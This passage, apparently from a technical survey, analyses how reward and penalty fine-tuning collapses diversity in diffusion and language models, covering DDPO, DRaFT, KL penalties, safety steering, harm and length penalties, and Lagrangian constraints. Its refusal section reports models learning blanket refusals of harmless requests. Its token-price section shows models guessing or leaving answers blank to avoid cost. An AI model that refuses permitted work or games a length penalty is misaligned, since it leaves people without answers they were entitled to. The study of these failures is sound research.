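A high reward makes every step that led to the image more likely. The reward can be any number a program computes from the finished image, such as its file size.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, a faster method for rewards that are differentiable. DRaFT calculates how each pixel affects the reward and traces that effect back through the denoising steps to the network's weights. It raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Tracing back through all 50 steps worked worse than tracing back through only the last step, because the gradients grew too large. On a benchmark of human preferences, the original model scored 0.270, the model trained through all 50 steps scored 0.303, and the model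 trained through only the last step scored 0.347. Training through the last step still changed the whole process, because the same network performs every step.

### What a reward for small files does

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator, on prompts naming 398 kinds of animal. When they rewarded small files, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed the animals. Clark and colleagues used a slightly different reward, which penalized the difference between an image and its compressed copy. Their images also had plain backgrounds and little fine detail. Neither group reported blank images.

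Both teams also tried the opposite reward, for images that are hard to compress and so make large files. This produced noise and sharp edges. With enough training, Black and colleagues' images lost all recognizable content and became noise. Clark and colleagues saw strong textures and images that lost meaning, such as an octopus with more than eight arms.

Neither team reports blank images, but this is only weak evidence that a reward for small files is safe. Black and colleagues chose their example images from the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. Their file-size reward ignores the prompt and they used no KL penalty, so a flat colour is close to the best possible output for every prompt. However, training starts from detailed images of animals and can pass through many simpler ones before it reaches a flat colour.

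These two papers don't measure the diversity of the images tuned for compressibility. The best available figures come from the generated faces of Barceló and colleagues, described earlier. As the faces became darker, their Vendi score rose above the original model's. At that stage of training, the reward had removed detail without making the faces more alike.

Aesthetic rewards, by contrast, make the images more alike. Clark and colleagues found that images improved at first, but that the models eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. In Barceló and colleagues' experiment, the tuned faces clustered around the original model's highest-scoring face. A plausible reason is that many different faces can be dark and smooth, whereas a learned aesthetic score may have one narrow peak. There was earlier evidence of this in the 2017 GAN experiment, where giving heavy weight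 to an estimate of human interest led to fewer distinct kinds of image.

Variety can also disappear in ways unrelated to the reward's purpose. Black and colleagues rewarded images that matched prompts such as an animal riding a bike or playing chess, as judged by an image-captioning model. The images matched the prompts better, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons or artwork. The team suggests that the original training data mostly showed such scenes as drawings, or that the captioning model recognized simple cartoons more easily.

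Clark and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic scorer, but the images still converged when they switched off 95% of it. They also added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. Weighting this reward heavily made the images more varied but also overly stylized, and it lowered their aesthetic scores.

### A penalty with a whole distribution at its minimum

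A heavier KL penalty usually preserves diversity, because the penalty is smallest when the fine-tuned model matches the original model's whole distribution. A heavier penalty on ink or file size tends to reduce diversity, because that penalty is smallest when the model produces only the image with the least ink or the smallest file.

Researchers disagree about how well the KL penalty protects against collapse. Juneja and colleagues treat it as a guarantee, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under ordinary settings the optimal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a single mode. Both arguments rest on the same tilted distribution.

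Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce either of two images, and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other. With a KL weight β of 0.01, the distribution that maximizes the KL-penalized reward makes the better image $e^{0.1/0.01}=e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. The worse image keeps a positive probability, as Juneja and colleagues prove, but it would appear only about 45 times in a million samples.

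| KL weight β | Odds in favour of the better image | Share of the worse image | Share with the KL direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.0045% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | effectively 0% | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used KL weight for language models, but the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the rewards. DDPO, for example, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If that is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 becomes 1, and a KL penalty would need ten times the weight to have the same effect. The rescaling may also speed up collapse, because it magnifies the small differences in reward that remain as the images become more alike.

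The last column of the table uses the likelihood-like formula from the earlier section on the best distribution, which applies when the KL penalty averages over the original model's outputs instead of the tuned model's. At β = 0.01, the worse image's share is about a thousand times what it is under the usual penalty. This supports Li's view in *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) that choosing a suitable divergence is an overlooked way to keep language models diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues think the KL penalty's direction matters less than its strength. Their view is most convincing when all good outputs earn the same reward, because the best distribution then keeps the original proportions among them in either direction.

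Raising the KL weight β does not always balance the good outputs more evenly. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one kind of output has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1, but the original model produces the first about 6.7 times as often. The optimal distribution has equal amounts of both when β is about 0.13. With a much smaller β, the higher-reward kind dominates, and with a larger one, the ratio moves back towards 6.7 to 1. A heavy KL penalty restores the original model's diversity along with any imbalance, and it keeps more of the poor outputs.

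### When the best distribution is varied but the model is not

GX-Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With KL weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two answers. In most cases it was 1, which the original model already produced more often.

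The shape of the best distribution explains only part of this result. Both answers earn the same reward, so the best distribution keeps the original ratio between them and therefore favours 1. The shape can't explain why some runs settled on 2. Those runs more closely resemble the random drift that Wang and colleagues found in path-finding models.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why a model may collapse even when the ideal distribution is varied. Under a yes-or-no reward, a tiny KL weight makes the ideal distribution approach the original model with its invalid outputs removed. A language model may be unable to represent that distribution, because it would have to adjust its choices correctly at every point where a text can branch. Among the distributions it can represent, those with the highest share of valid outputs tend to repeat a few safe ones.

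Suppose training can reach either a varied model that is valid 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.5 from the original, or a repetitive model that is valid 99.9% of the time, with a divergence of 8. The repetitive model's average reward is 0.049 higher, but its KL penalty is 7.5β larger, where β is the penalty weight. It therefore has the higher total only when β is below about 0.0065. The paper's prediction is qualitative and does not specify the weight at which a particular model would collapse.

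### How training amplifies common outputs

Sinha, Elango and Liu argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the average reward favours outputs that are already common. The average weights each reward by the probability of its output, so a common output influences training more than a rare one with the same reward.

They study a model with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each possible output. Let $p_i$ be the probability of output i and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Following the exact slope of the average reward gives

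$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose an image generator produces one good image 60% of the time, another equally good image 30% of the time and a bad image 10% of the time. The good images earn a reward of 1 and the bad one 0, so the average reward is 0.9 and both good images have an advantage of 0.1. The common one receives an update of 0.06 and the rare one 0.03. In a numerical solution of the equations, the ratio of their probabilities rises from 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1 when the bad image has fallen to 1%, and to about 10 to 1 at 0.1%. Discarding the bad images would have kept the ratio at 2 to 1.

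This amplification happens without any sampling noise or difference in quality between the good images. The paper's stronger claim, that collapse is inevitable, needs qualifying. In the example, the ratio changes more and more slowly as the bad image's probability falls. If that probability were zero, both good images would have zero advantage and the ratio would not change.

The equation also covers only the reward term. With a KL penalty pulling the model towards the original, exact training in this simple setting would end at the tilted distribution and keep the 2-to-1 ratio. Real training stops before that point and uses a network whose outputs share weights, so the amplification may still matter in practice.

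In a small grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward but made one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a model with GRPO, a common method that compares rewards within a group of samples. The model reached both destinations early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for randomness.

### Rewards for rare outputs

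Sinha and colleagues correct the imbalance by dividing each reward by the probability of its output. Training then converges to a distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to its reward, so outputs with equal rewards become equally common. They estimate the probability from how often an output occurs in the current group of samples, and they set a minimum for this estimate so that a very rare output doesn't get an extremely large reward.

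The test used puzzles with many correct answers, and the language models were trained with a KL penalty throughout. The table shows the share of all correct answers that the trained models found.

| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | Rewards divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Causes behind a set of observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 9.5% | 60.7% |

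Sinha and colleagues' results for molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, their new method found 1,478 different high-scoring molecules and the baseline found 1. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same baseline on a task with the same name and scoring threshold, and it found 5,433. Either the settings differed in some important way or the baseline worked unusually badly in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

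If probability is proportional to reward, bad outputs can account for most of the probability when there are many of them. If one output has a reward of 1 and a thousand bad ones have a reward of 0.01 each, the bad outputs together have 91% of the probability. A yes-or-no reward avoids this because bad outputs get a reward of 0.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that the tilted distribution itself becomes even. They choose a good output z that the original model $p_0$ often produces. For every other output x above a quality threshold, they replace the reward with

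$$\bar r(x)=r(z)+\beta\,\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_0(x)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the tilted distribution cancels $p_0(x)$, so every output above the threshold has the same probability. The change to the reward can be very small. If the original model gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, the rare answer needs a bonus of β log 30 to become equally likely, which is 0.034 at β = 0.01.

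With this change, many runs on the 1-or-2 task gave both answers about equally often and still followed the required format. In open-ended chat, the number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 with GRPO to between 4.14 and 4.62, but a measure of diversity in meaning was no higher than with GRPO and remained below the original model's.

Both methods are difficult to apply directly to images. The first needs to count repeated outputs, but a generator almost never makes exactly the same image twice. DiverseGRPO avoids this problem by grouping images with similar content and giving extra reward to those in small groups. The second method needs the probability of a finished output under the original model, which is impractical to calculate exactly for a diffusion model. It also discards the original model's relative probabilities for outputs above the threshold, so a strange image with a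 mistakenly high score would count as much as a natural one.

### Why a KL penalty may not protect composition

Image generators have another weakness because they form different features at different stages of denoising. Barceló and colleagues started generating images with a tuned model and switched to the original partway through. The tuned model had the most influence during the early, noisy steps, which tend to determine broad features such as facial structure or hair type, while later steps determine details such as skin texture.

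The KL penalty for a whole denoising run is the sum of the penalties for its steps. With a standard sampler, the penalty for one step is

$$\text{KL}_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{SNR}_{t-1}-\text{SNR}_t\big)\,\|\hat x_0-\hat x_0^{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and $\hat x_0$ and $\hat x_0^{\text{ref}}$ are the tuned and original models' guesses at the clean image. Since the ratio rises very little during the early steps, changing the guess there costs little. For example, if an early step raises the signal's share of the image's variance from 1% to 2%, the ratio rises by about 0.01. If a late step raises the share from 98% to 99%, the ratio rises by 50. The same change to the guess therefore costs almost 5,000 times as much in the late step.

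Changing the composition usually alters the guess more than changing the texture does, which offsets some of this difference. But once an early step has fixed a composition, the tuned model can follow the original model for the rest of the run and add almost nothing more to the KL divergence. In principle, dropping nine of ten equally likely compositions adds only about 2.3 in total, as it did for the digits. Slightly changing the texture of every image can add more, even though people would hardly notice it.

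Clark and colleagues tested a KL penalty computed only at the last denoising step, where it mainly protects fine detail. They checked whether a model tuned on one measure of human preference also did well on another. Scaling down the learned weight changes after training worked better than the KL penalty or early stopping. They could also adjust the scaling without retraining, whereas each KL weight required its own training run. They did not measure diversity in this comparison.

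Barceló and colleagues leave the early denoising steps out of training. They take a clean image, add noise up to an intermediate step, and train the model only on removing that noise, using several attempts from the same starting image. The broad features are already in place, so the reward mainly affects the details. In a second version, the training procedure chooses the starting step by comparing the gain in reward with the change in the images.

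Training only on late steps does not by itself prevent collapse, however. Even models trained through the last step alone collapsed under Clark and colleagues' aesthetic reward, because the changed network also carried out the early steps. DiverseGRPO addresses the early steps more directly by constraining them more strongly than the late ones, which counteracts the small penalty for changing the composition there.

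## Safety and length penalties in image and language models

A black square contains no nudity or violence, so it satisfies any rule that only forbids harmful images. Similarly, a language model can avoid harmful text by refusing to answer and minimize length by returning an empty answer. How close real models come to these outputs depends on how heavily developers penalize harm or length and on what else they reward.

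### Steering images away from harm

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues took an approach that changes no weights and adds no penalty to training. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, instead steer Stable Diffusion while it generates. At each denoising step, the model normally predicts the noise ε in the current image z twice, with the prompt p and without it, and exaggerates the difference. Safe Latent Diffusion adds another prediction for a text S that lists unwanted content, such as violence and nudity, and moves away from it:

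$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z)+g\,\big[\epsilon(z,p)-\epsilon(z)-\mu\,(\epsilon(z,S)-\epsilon(z))\big]$$

The number g sets the influence of the prompt. The factor μ sets the strength of the steering and is zero wherever the prompt is not moving the image towards the unwanted content. This strength works much like a penalty weight, but it acts during generation rather than training.

The team tested four strengths. They measured safety on 4,703 real prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, and FID on ordinary captions.

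| Setting | Steps before steering starts | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.76 |

FID got worse at each step, but at every setting 62 to 64% of users judged the steered image at least as good as the original. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that safety does not sacrifice quality. However, the users compared images in pairs, and these comparisons can't measure whether a large set of images has become more alike.

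In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) generated sets of images from the same kind of risky prompt, using three random seeds (starting noise patterns) per prompt. They reduced each image to its main components of variation and measured how far the images lay from the centre of their cluster. At the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the images shrank into three distinct clusters, matching the number of seeds.

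Vice and colleagues infer that the images collapsed towards an average picture determined by the seed. If so, different prompts produced similar images when generation started from the same noise. This is plausible because, at maximum strength, the steering starts at the first step, when the composition is still forming. It also applies almost everywhere in the image and uses the same list of unwanted content for every prompt.

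| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID | Reduction in distance from cluster centre |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 46.5 | 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 38.3 | 15,330 |
| SafeCLIP | 45.2 | 16,075 |
| Vice and colleagues' method, strongest setting | 57.1 | 1,556 |

SafeCLIP, which retrains the part of the model that processes the prompt, produced the same kind of clusters. The reductions are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the paper doesn't give the original model's distance. The team was also comparing its own method with competitors, on prompts where a safety method is supposed to change the images. But the clusters also appeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1, so they are unlikely to be specific to one model.

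FID improved here while variety fell, but in the earlier study FID got worse as steering grew stronger. The prompts probably explain the difference. Many of the risky prompts ask for paintings or fantasy scenes, which don't resemble natural photographs. Steering can make these images more like photographs and also more like one another. For a single feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the original images have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the distance is 9. If steering then moves the mean to 1 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.2, the distance falls to 1.64, even though the images' spread has shrunk by four fifths.

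### Images that stop following the prompt

A safety method can also leave images realistic and varied while making them match their prompts less well. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that fine-tune the text encoder, which turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. These methods move the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards safe ones.

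One such method, DES, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23. But its score fell from 76.3 to 71.6 on TIFA, which uses questions to check whether an image contains the right objects, colours and counts. On food prompts, the score fell by 13%.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the problem to the embeddings of harmless prompts, which had moved closer together. They measure the spread as

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2$$

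where the $z_i$ are the embeddings of B harmless prompts, scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ is their mean. DES reduced the spread to 80% of the original. Another method reduced it to 72%, and its TIFA score fell to 63.1.

Most of these methods try to protect harmless prompts by rewarding a high cosine similarity between each embedding and its original. But this reward hardly falls when the embeddings contract. For example, if tuning pulls every embedding slightly towards the common mean, reducing the spread by a fifth from 0.5 to 0.4, the cosine similarity between each new embedding and its original is still about 0.995.

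Yousaf and colleagues added one term that penalizes any spread below the original model's and another that preserves similarities between neighbouring prompts. The TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and attacks designed to produce unsafe images succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original model. This is better evidence than the correlation between spread and score, because the team changed the embeddings and the score rose, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two terms.

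Vice and colleagues found a similar problem with harmless phrases that sound like banned content, such as "gut-wrenching laughter" or "shooting for the stars". They measured how far three safety methods moved concepts towards what the model produces without any prompt. Receler moved the banned concepts 12.8% closer and the harmless phrases 13.8% closer. SafeCLIP moved them 16.6% and 17.5% closer, respectively. In one example, SafeCLIP removed both the knife and the meat from a picture of a chef slicing meat.

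### When avoiding harm is the only reward

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with reinforcement learning and compared several rewards. Most use CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. In the table, a higher CLIP score is better, and a nudity detector produces the unsafe score.

| Reward | CLIP score | FID | Unsafe score |
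|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.07 | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| Match ordinary prompts, avoid unsafe ones | 28.76 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| The same, plus a penalty of −5 | 28.44 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
| Avoid unsafe prompts only | 23.31 | 167.49 | 0.018 |
| Match a safer version of unsafe prompts | 28.74 | 98.52 | 0.002 |

The penalty of −5 applies whenever a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, classifies an image as matching a description of unsafe content. The penalty made the images safer and raised FID only from 99.59 to 103.40. The original model's FID was 90.91, so most of the total increase occurred without the penalty.

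The penalty may have done little damage because the training method, GRPO, adjusts each image's reward by subtracting the average for its group and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one image in a group of four gets −5 and the others have equal scores, its adjusted reward is −1.73 and theirs is 0.58. A penalty of −50 would give the same numbers. However, a large penalty makes the other rewards in that group count for less. If two of the safe images differ by 0.02 in their match to the prompt, that difference shrinks to about 0.009 after the adjustment.

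Kumar and colleagues attribute the higher FID to the penalty being discrete and non-differentiable. This explanation is not convincing on its own, because GRPO never differentiates the reward.

Removing the reward for matching ordinary prompts had a far greater effect. The model was then rewarded only for producing images unlike the unsafe descriptions, and it collapsed towards structureless images that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe. This result is close to the blank page, and it came from a missing task reward rather than an unusually large penalty. The method's KL term would not necessarily prevent it, because the term compares the model with its previous iteration rather than with the original, and so limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can drift.

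The reward in the last row of the table avoids this trivial solution. For an unsafe prompt, it shifts the prompt's embedding towards safe descriptions and rewards images that match the shifted embedding. A structureless image matches it poorly, so the model has to draw something specific. This reward gave the lowest unsafe score.

These figures don't isolate diversity, and the team reports no separate measure of it. The structureless images are certainly worse and probably less varied. The team also suggests that some competing methods get good FID scores by losing diversity, but it doesn't measure that either.

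*OPSD-Erase* (2026) trains a model on the intermediate images that the model itself reaches during sampling. It strongly suppressed sexual content in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a newer model, Z-Image, while the images stayed visually coherent. Coherence reflects quality rather than diversity, so this result does not show whether the images became more alike.

### Charging the safety mechanism

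Another way to limit the damage is to put a price on the safety mechanism itself. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the image generator unchanged and train a small controller to steer it. Every few denoising steps, the controller estimates how unsafe the image is becoming and chooses a steering strength a between 0 and 1. Its reward for that step is

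$$r=w_s\,(s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{after}})-w_i\,a^2-w_d\,\|z-z_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

where s is the estimated harm, z the steered image and $z_{\text{base}}$ the image without steering. The weights $w_s$, $w_i$ and $w_d$ set the value of reducing harm, the price of intervening and the price of departing from the original image.

If steering with strength $a$ reduces the weighted harm by $ba$, and the last term is ignored, the best strength is $b/(2w_i)$, up to the limit of 1. For a harmless image, $b$ is close to zero, so it is best for the controller to leave the image alone. Because the penalty grows with the square of $a$, two interventions at half strength add half as much penalty as one at full strength.

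The trivial solution is now never to intervene, because a controller that does nothing incurs no penalty. The reward for reducing harm gives the controller a reason to act.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with selective steering, 21% of images from risky prompts were inappropriate, compared with 23% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting and 41% with no safety method. Selective steering had an FID of 15.76 (lower is better), compared with 18.79 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 14.43 with no safety method. Steering at a fixed half strength had an FID of 17.21, which suggests that deciding when to intervene helps.

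Han and Lee attribute part of this result to the penalty, but they never tested removing it alone. When they removed a final reward for attractive images that match their prompts, FID rose to 18.43, so that reward may account for most of the benefit. They also didn't measure diversity.

### Refusal as a safe answer to everything

When a language model refuses a request, its answer contains no dangerous instructions or offensive remarks. The same one-sentence apology works for almost any request, so the model can learn to reuse it. A harm penalty based only on the answer's text will be near zero for this apology, even when refusing does harm, such as when someone needs urgent medical advice.

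A refusal, unlike a blank page, is sometimes the right output, but an imperfect judge also scores good answers as somewhat harmful. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer process needs an ordinary technical answer, but the judge may give that answer a high harm score because of the word "kill".

The tilted distribution shows when refusals take over. Suppose that the original model refuses 1% of the time, a helpful answer earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0, and the KL weight β is 0.1. If the judge gives the helpful answer a harm cost c and the refusal a cost of zero, the odds of a refusal are

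$$\frac{p(\text{refuse})}{p(\text{help})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda c-1}{0.1}\right)$$

Refusals reach half of all responses when λ is about 1.46/c.

| Judge's cost for a helpful answer | λ at which half of responses are refusals |
|---|---|
| 1 (dangerous request) | 1.5 |
| 0.5 (unclear request) | 2.9 |
| 0.1 (harmless but alarming request) | 14.6 |

A penalty weight of λ = 5 would make the model refuse the dangerous request and answer the harmless one, so a harm penalty doesn't have to cause excessive refusal. But the refusal rate for the harmless request rises abruptly at higher weights, from 1% at λ = 10 to 99.6% at λ = 20. A better judge widens the range of workable weights because it gives harmless answers lower harm scores.

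If a language model trains only on dangerous requests, refusing is always the right response in training, and nothing discourages the model from refusing harmless requests too. The image model trained only to avoid unsafe prompts had a similar problem.

Cui and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, a large set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and found that language models that rejected more of the dangerous requests generally rejected more of the harmless ones too. But the models also differed in size, data and training, so the result doesn't show the effect of raising one model's penalty weight.

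In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm. They then compared several fixed weights on harm with a weight that training adjusts to keep average harm below a limit. The highest and lowest fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Intermediate weights did better, but still worse than the adjusted one. An adjusted weight can fall once the answers are safe enough, whereas a fixed weight keeps rewarding further reductions in harm.

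### The price of a token

Models that reason in writing can use thousands of tokens on a problem, and developers pay for each one. A simple way to shorten the reasoning is to reward correctness minus a price κ per token:

$$\text{expected reward}=P(\text{correct})-\kappa n$$

where n is the number of tokens. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard multiple-choice questions. Working through an easy question takes 500 tokens and gives the right answer 98% of the time. A medium question takes 4,000 tokens and gives 90%, and a hard one takes 12,000 tokens and gives 50%. For any question, the model can also guess, which takes 50 tokens and is right 25% of the time.

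Guessing beats working on a medium question when

$$0.25-50\kappa>0.90-4000\kappa$$

or when κ is above about 0.00016, which is 0.16 per thousand tokens. For hard questions, the limit is only 0.02 per thousand, and for easy ones it is 1.6.

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Questions the model works through | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 5,500 | 79% |
| 0.05 | Easy and medium | 1,517 | 71% |
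| 0.2 | Easy | 200 | 49% |
| 2 | None (guesses all) | 50 | 25% |
| 6 | None (leaves all blank) | 0 | 0% |

A length penalty of 0.05 cuts length by 72% and lowers accuracy by only eight percentage points, but the whole loss falls on the hard questions, which the model no longer attempts. Average accuracy over the test would not show this, just as average legibility did not show the missing 8s in the digit example.

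In practice, much of the written reasoning may be unnecessary. If a model can solve the medium questions equally well in 2,500 tokens, even a tiny length penalty favours the shorter solution, and accuracy doesn't fall. How much a length penalty harms accuracy therefore depends on how much unnecessary reasoning the model wrote without the penalty.

The form of the penalty matters too. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reduce the reward only for correct answers, by an amount that depends on how long each answer is compared with other correct answers to the same question. The reward is

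$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\big(1-\alpha f(n)\big)$$

where f lies between 0 and 1 and α sets the pressure towards brevity. By training at several values of α, they obtained models with different reasoning lengths, and found that they could shorten the reasoning substantially while keeping most of the accuracy.

The formula helps explain this result. A correct answer keeps at least 1 − α of its reward, however long it is, and an empty answer earns nothing at any α. At α = 0.4, working through the hard questions earns at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on average, while guessing earns at most 0.25. Under a per-token penalty, by contrast, guessing earns more once the penalty exceeds 0.02 per thousand tokens.

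Language models can also favour empty outputs without a length penalty. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) searched exhaustively for the most probable translation of each sentence under a model and found that it was empty for more than half of the sentences.

The likelihood score can favor an empty translation because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.012. An empty translation with a probability of 0.02 would score higher, even though random sampling would produce it only 2% of the time. The model's distribution may therefore be reasonable even when its most probable output is useless.

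### Filtering out stories with injuries

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a safety method that does not penalise the generator. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a language model proposes continuations of a text, and a classifier filters out any that might describe an injury. The researchers found that they could set the classifier's threshold to reject anything even slightly risky without significantly affecting the quality of the remaining text.

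The filter works like a yes-or-no rule, so it keeps the accepted texts in their original proportions, whereas a heavy penalty on the risk score would favour the blandest text available. An empty continuation would also pass the filter, but it would become more common only by the same factor as every other accepted text.

A filter can reduce variety even when the average quality of the accepted text is good. A cautious classifier may reject many harmless texts of one kind. Suppose that 5% of continuations are set in hospitals, and that the filter rejects 80% of these but only 5% of the rest. The filter then rejects fewer than 9% of all continuations, but hospital scenes fall to 1.1% of the accepted text. Readers who judge the accepted continuations individually would have no reason to notice that most of the hospital scenes are missing.

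## Thresholds, hard constraints and diversity terms as remedies

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalty weights because builders can't tell from a requirement which weight will meet it. Suppose a company wants its model's answers to average at most 500 words. A fixed weight sets how much shorter answers count relative to performance on the task. It doesn't set the average length directly, so builders usually find a suitable weight by training the model repeatedly.

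In one of their tests, a small image classifier had to switch off at least half of its connections. A systematic search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target. Overshooting the target did no visible harm, since training accuracy stayed above 99.9% throughout. Overshooting did reduce accuracy in another test, where a simple classifier sorted 400 points into two equal classes and had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. At penalty weights up to 1, the average probability stayed between 50% and 54%. At the next weight tested, 2.15, it jumped to 75% and accuracy fell from 99.5% to 74%. At a weight of 100, the classifier met the constraint by putting nearly every point in class 0, and it was right half the time.

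They also object that fixed weights hide decisions, because lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. A stated level is a claim that other people can check, and they can see when it changes.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

The alternative they illustrate is the Lagrangian method. With a budget b for the average cost, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[c(x)]-b\big)$$

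Training alternates between an ordinary step on the network and an update of the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[c(x)]-b)\big)$$

where η is a step size. While the average cost exceeds the budget, λ rises. Once the cost falls below the budget, λ falls too, possibly to zero, and the network can attend to the task again. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. Safe RLHF adjusts its weight on harm in this way.

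On the 70% task, the Lagrangian method hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes that Ramirez and colleagues tried, at 84% accuracy, while none of the same 20 values worked as a fixed weight. The Lagrangian method's weight settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring values in the sweep, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works. The method's advantage is therefore mainly that it needs less searching. Each of its training runs took about 5% longer on this task and under 2% longer for the image classifier.

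However, the weight λ can oscillate. It accumulates past violations, so by the time the cost first reaches the budget, λ is usually too high and the cost keeps falling. λ then comes down too late, and the cost rises above the budget again. A common fix is a PI controller, which sets λ from the current violation as well as the accumulated total, so part of λ falls as soon as the violation shrinks. This adds a damping coefficient that the builder has to choose.

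An overshoot in λ could do lasting damage to a generative model trained only on rewards. Reward training can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, so if the model almost stops drawing 8s while λ is too high, they may not come back when λ falls.

### What a budget does to the ink example

In the earlier example, three kinds of picture use 1, 2 and 4 units of ink, with an average of 1.9. A budget of 2 would change nothing, because λ would stay at zero. The same formulas give the following optimal shares for tighter budgets.

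| Budget | Objective | λ | Blank | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Tilted reference | 0.40 | 0.2% | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| | Likelihood | 0.52 | 0% | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.0 | Tilted reference | 2.9 | 3% | 94% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| | Likelihood | 1.0 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.1 | Tilted reference | 8.4 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| | Likelihood | 10 | 93% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

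A budget of 1.5 keeps all three kinds under either objective, but the darkest pictures still lose more than half of their share. The budget only selects the weight, so the resulting distribution is the same as a fixed weight of 0.40 or 0.52 would give.

A budget of 0.1 forces collapse, whatever the training method. Every real picture needs at least one unit, so at least 90% of the output has to be blank. If the reference model never produced blanks, no tilted version of it could average less than one unit. The weight would then rise without limit, and the model would eventually draw only the lightest kind of picture. A weight that never stops growing is a useful warning because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, it often means that the constraint can't be satisfied.

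### Trade-offs that no fixed weight reaches

Some budgets cannot be reached with any fixed penalty weight. The reason is visible on a plot with task loss on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis, where better solutions lie towards the lower left corner. The best achievable solutions form a curve from the upper left, where the loss is low and the cost high, to the lower right. Minimizing a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler towards the corner, at a slope set by the weight, as far as it can go while still touching the achievable points. If the curve bows towards the corner, changing the slope brings the ruler to each point in turn. If it bulges away from the corner, the ruler always finishes at one of the two ends.

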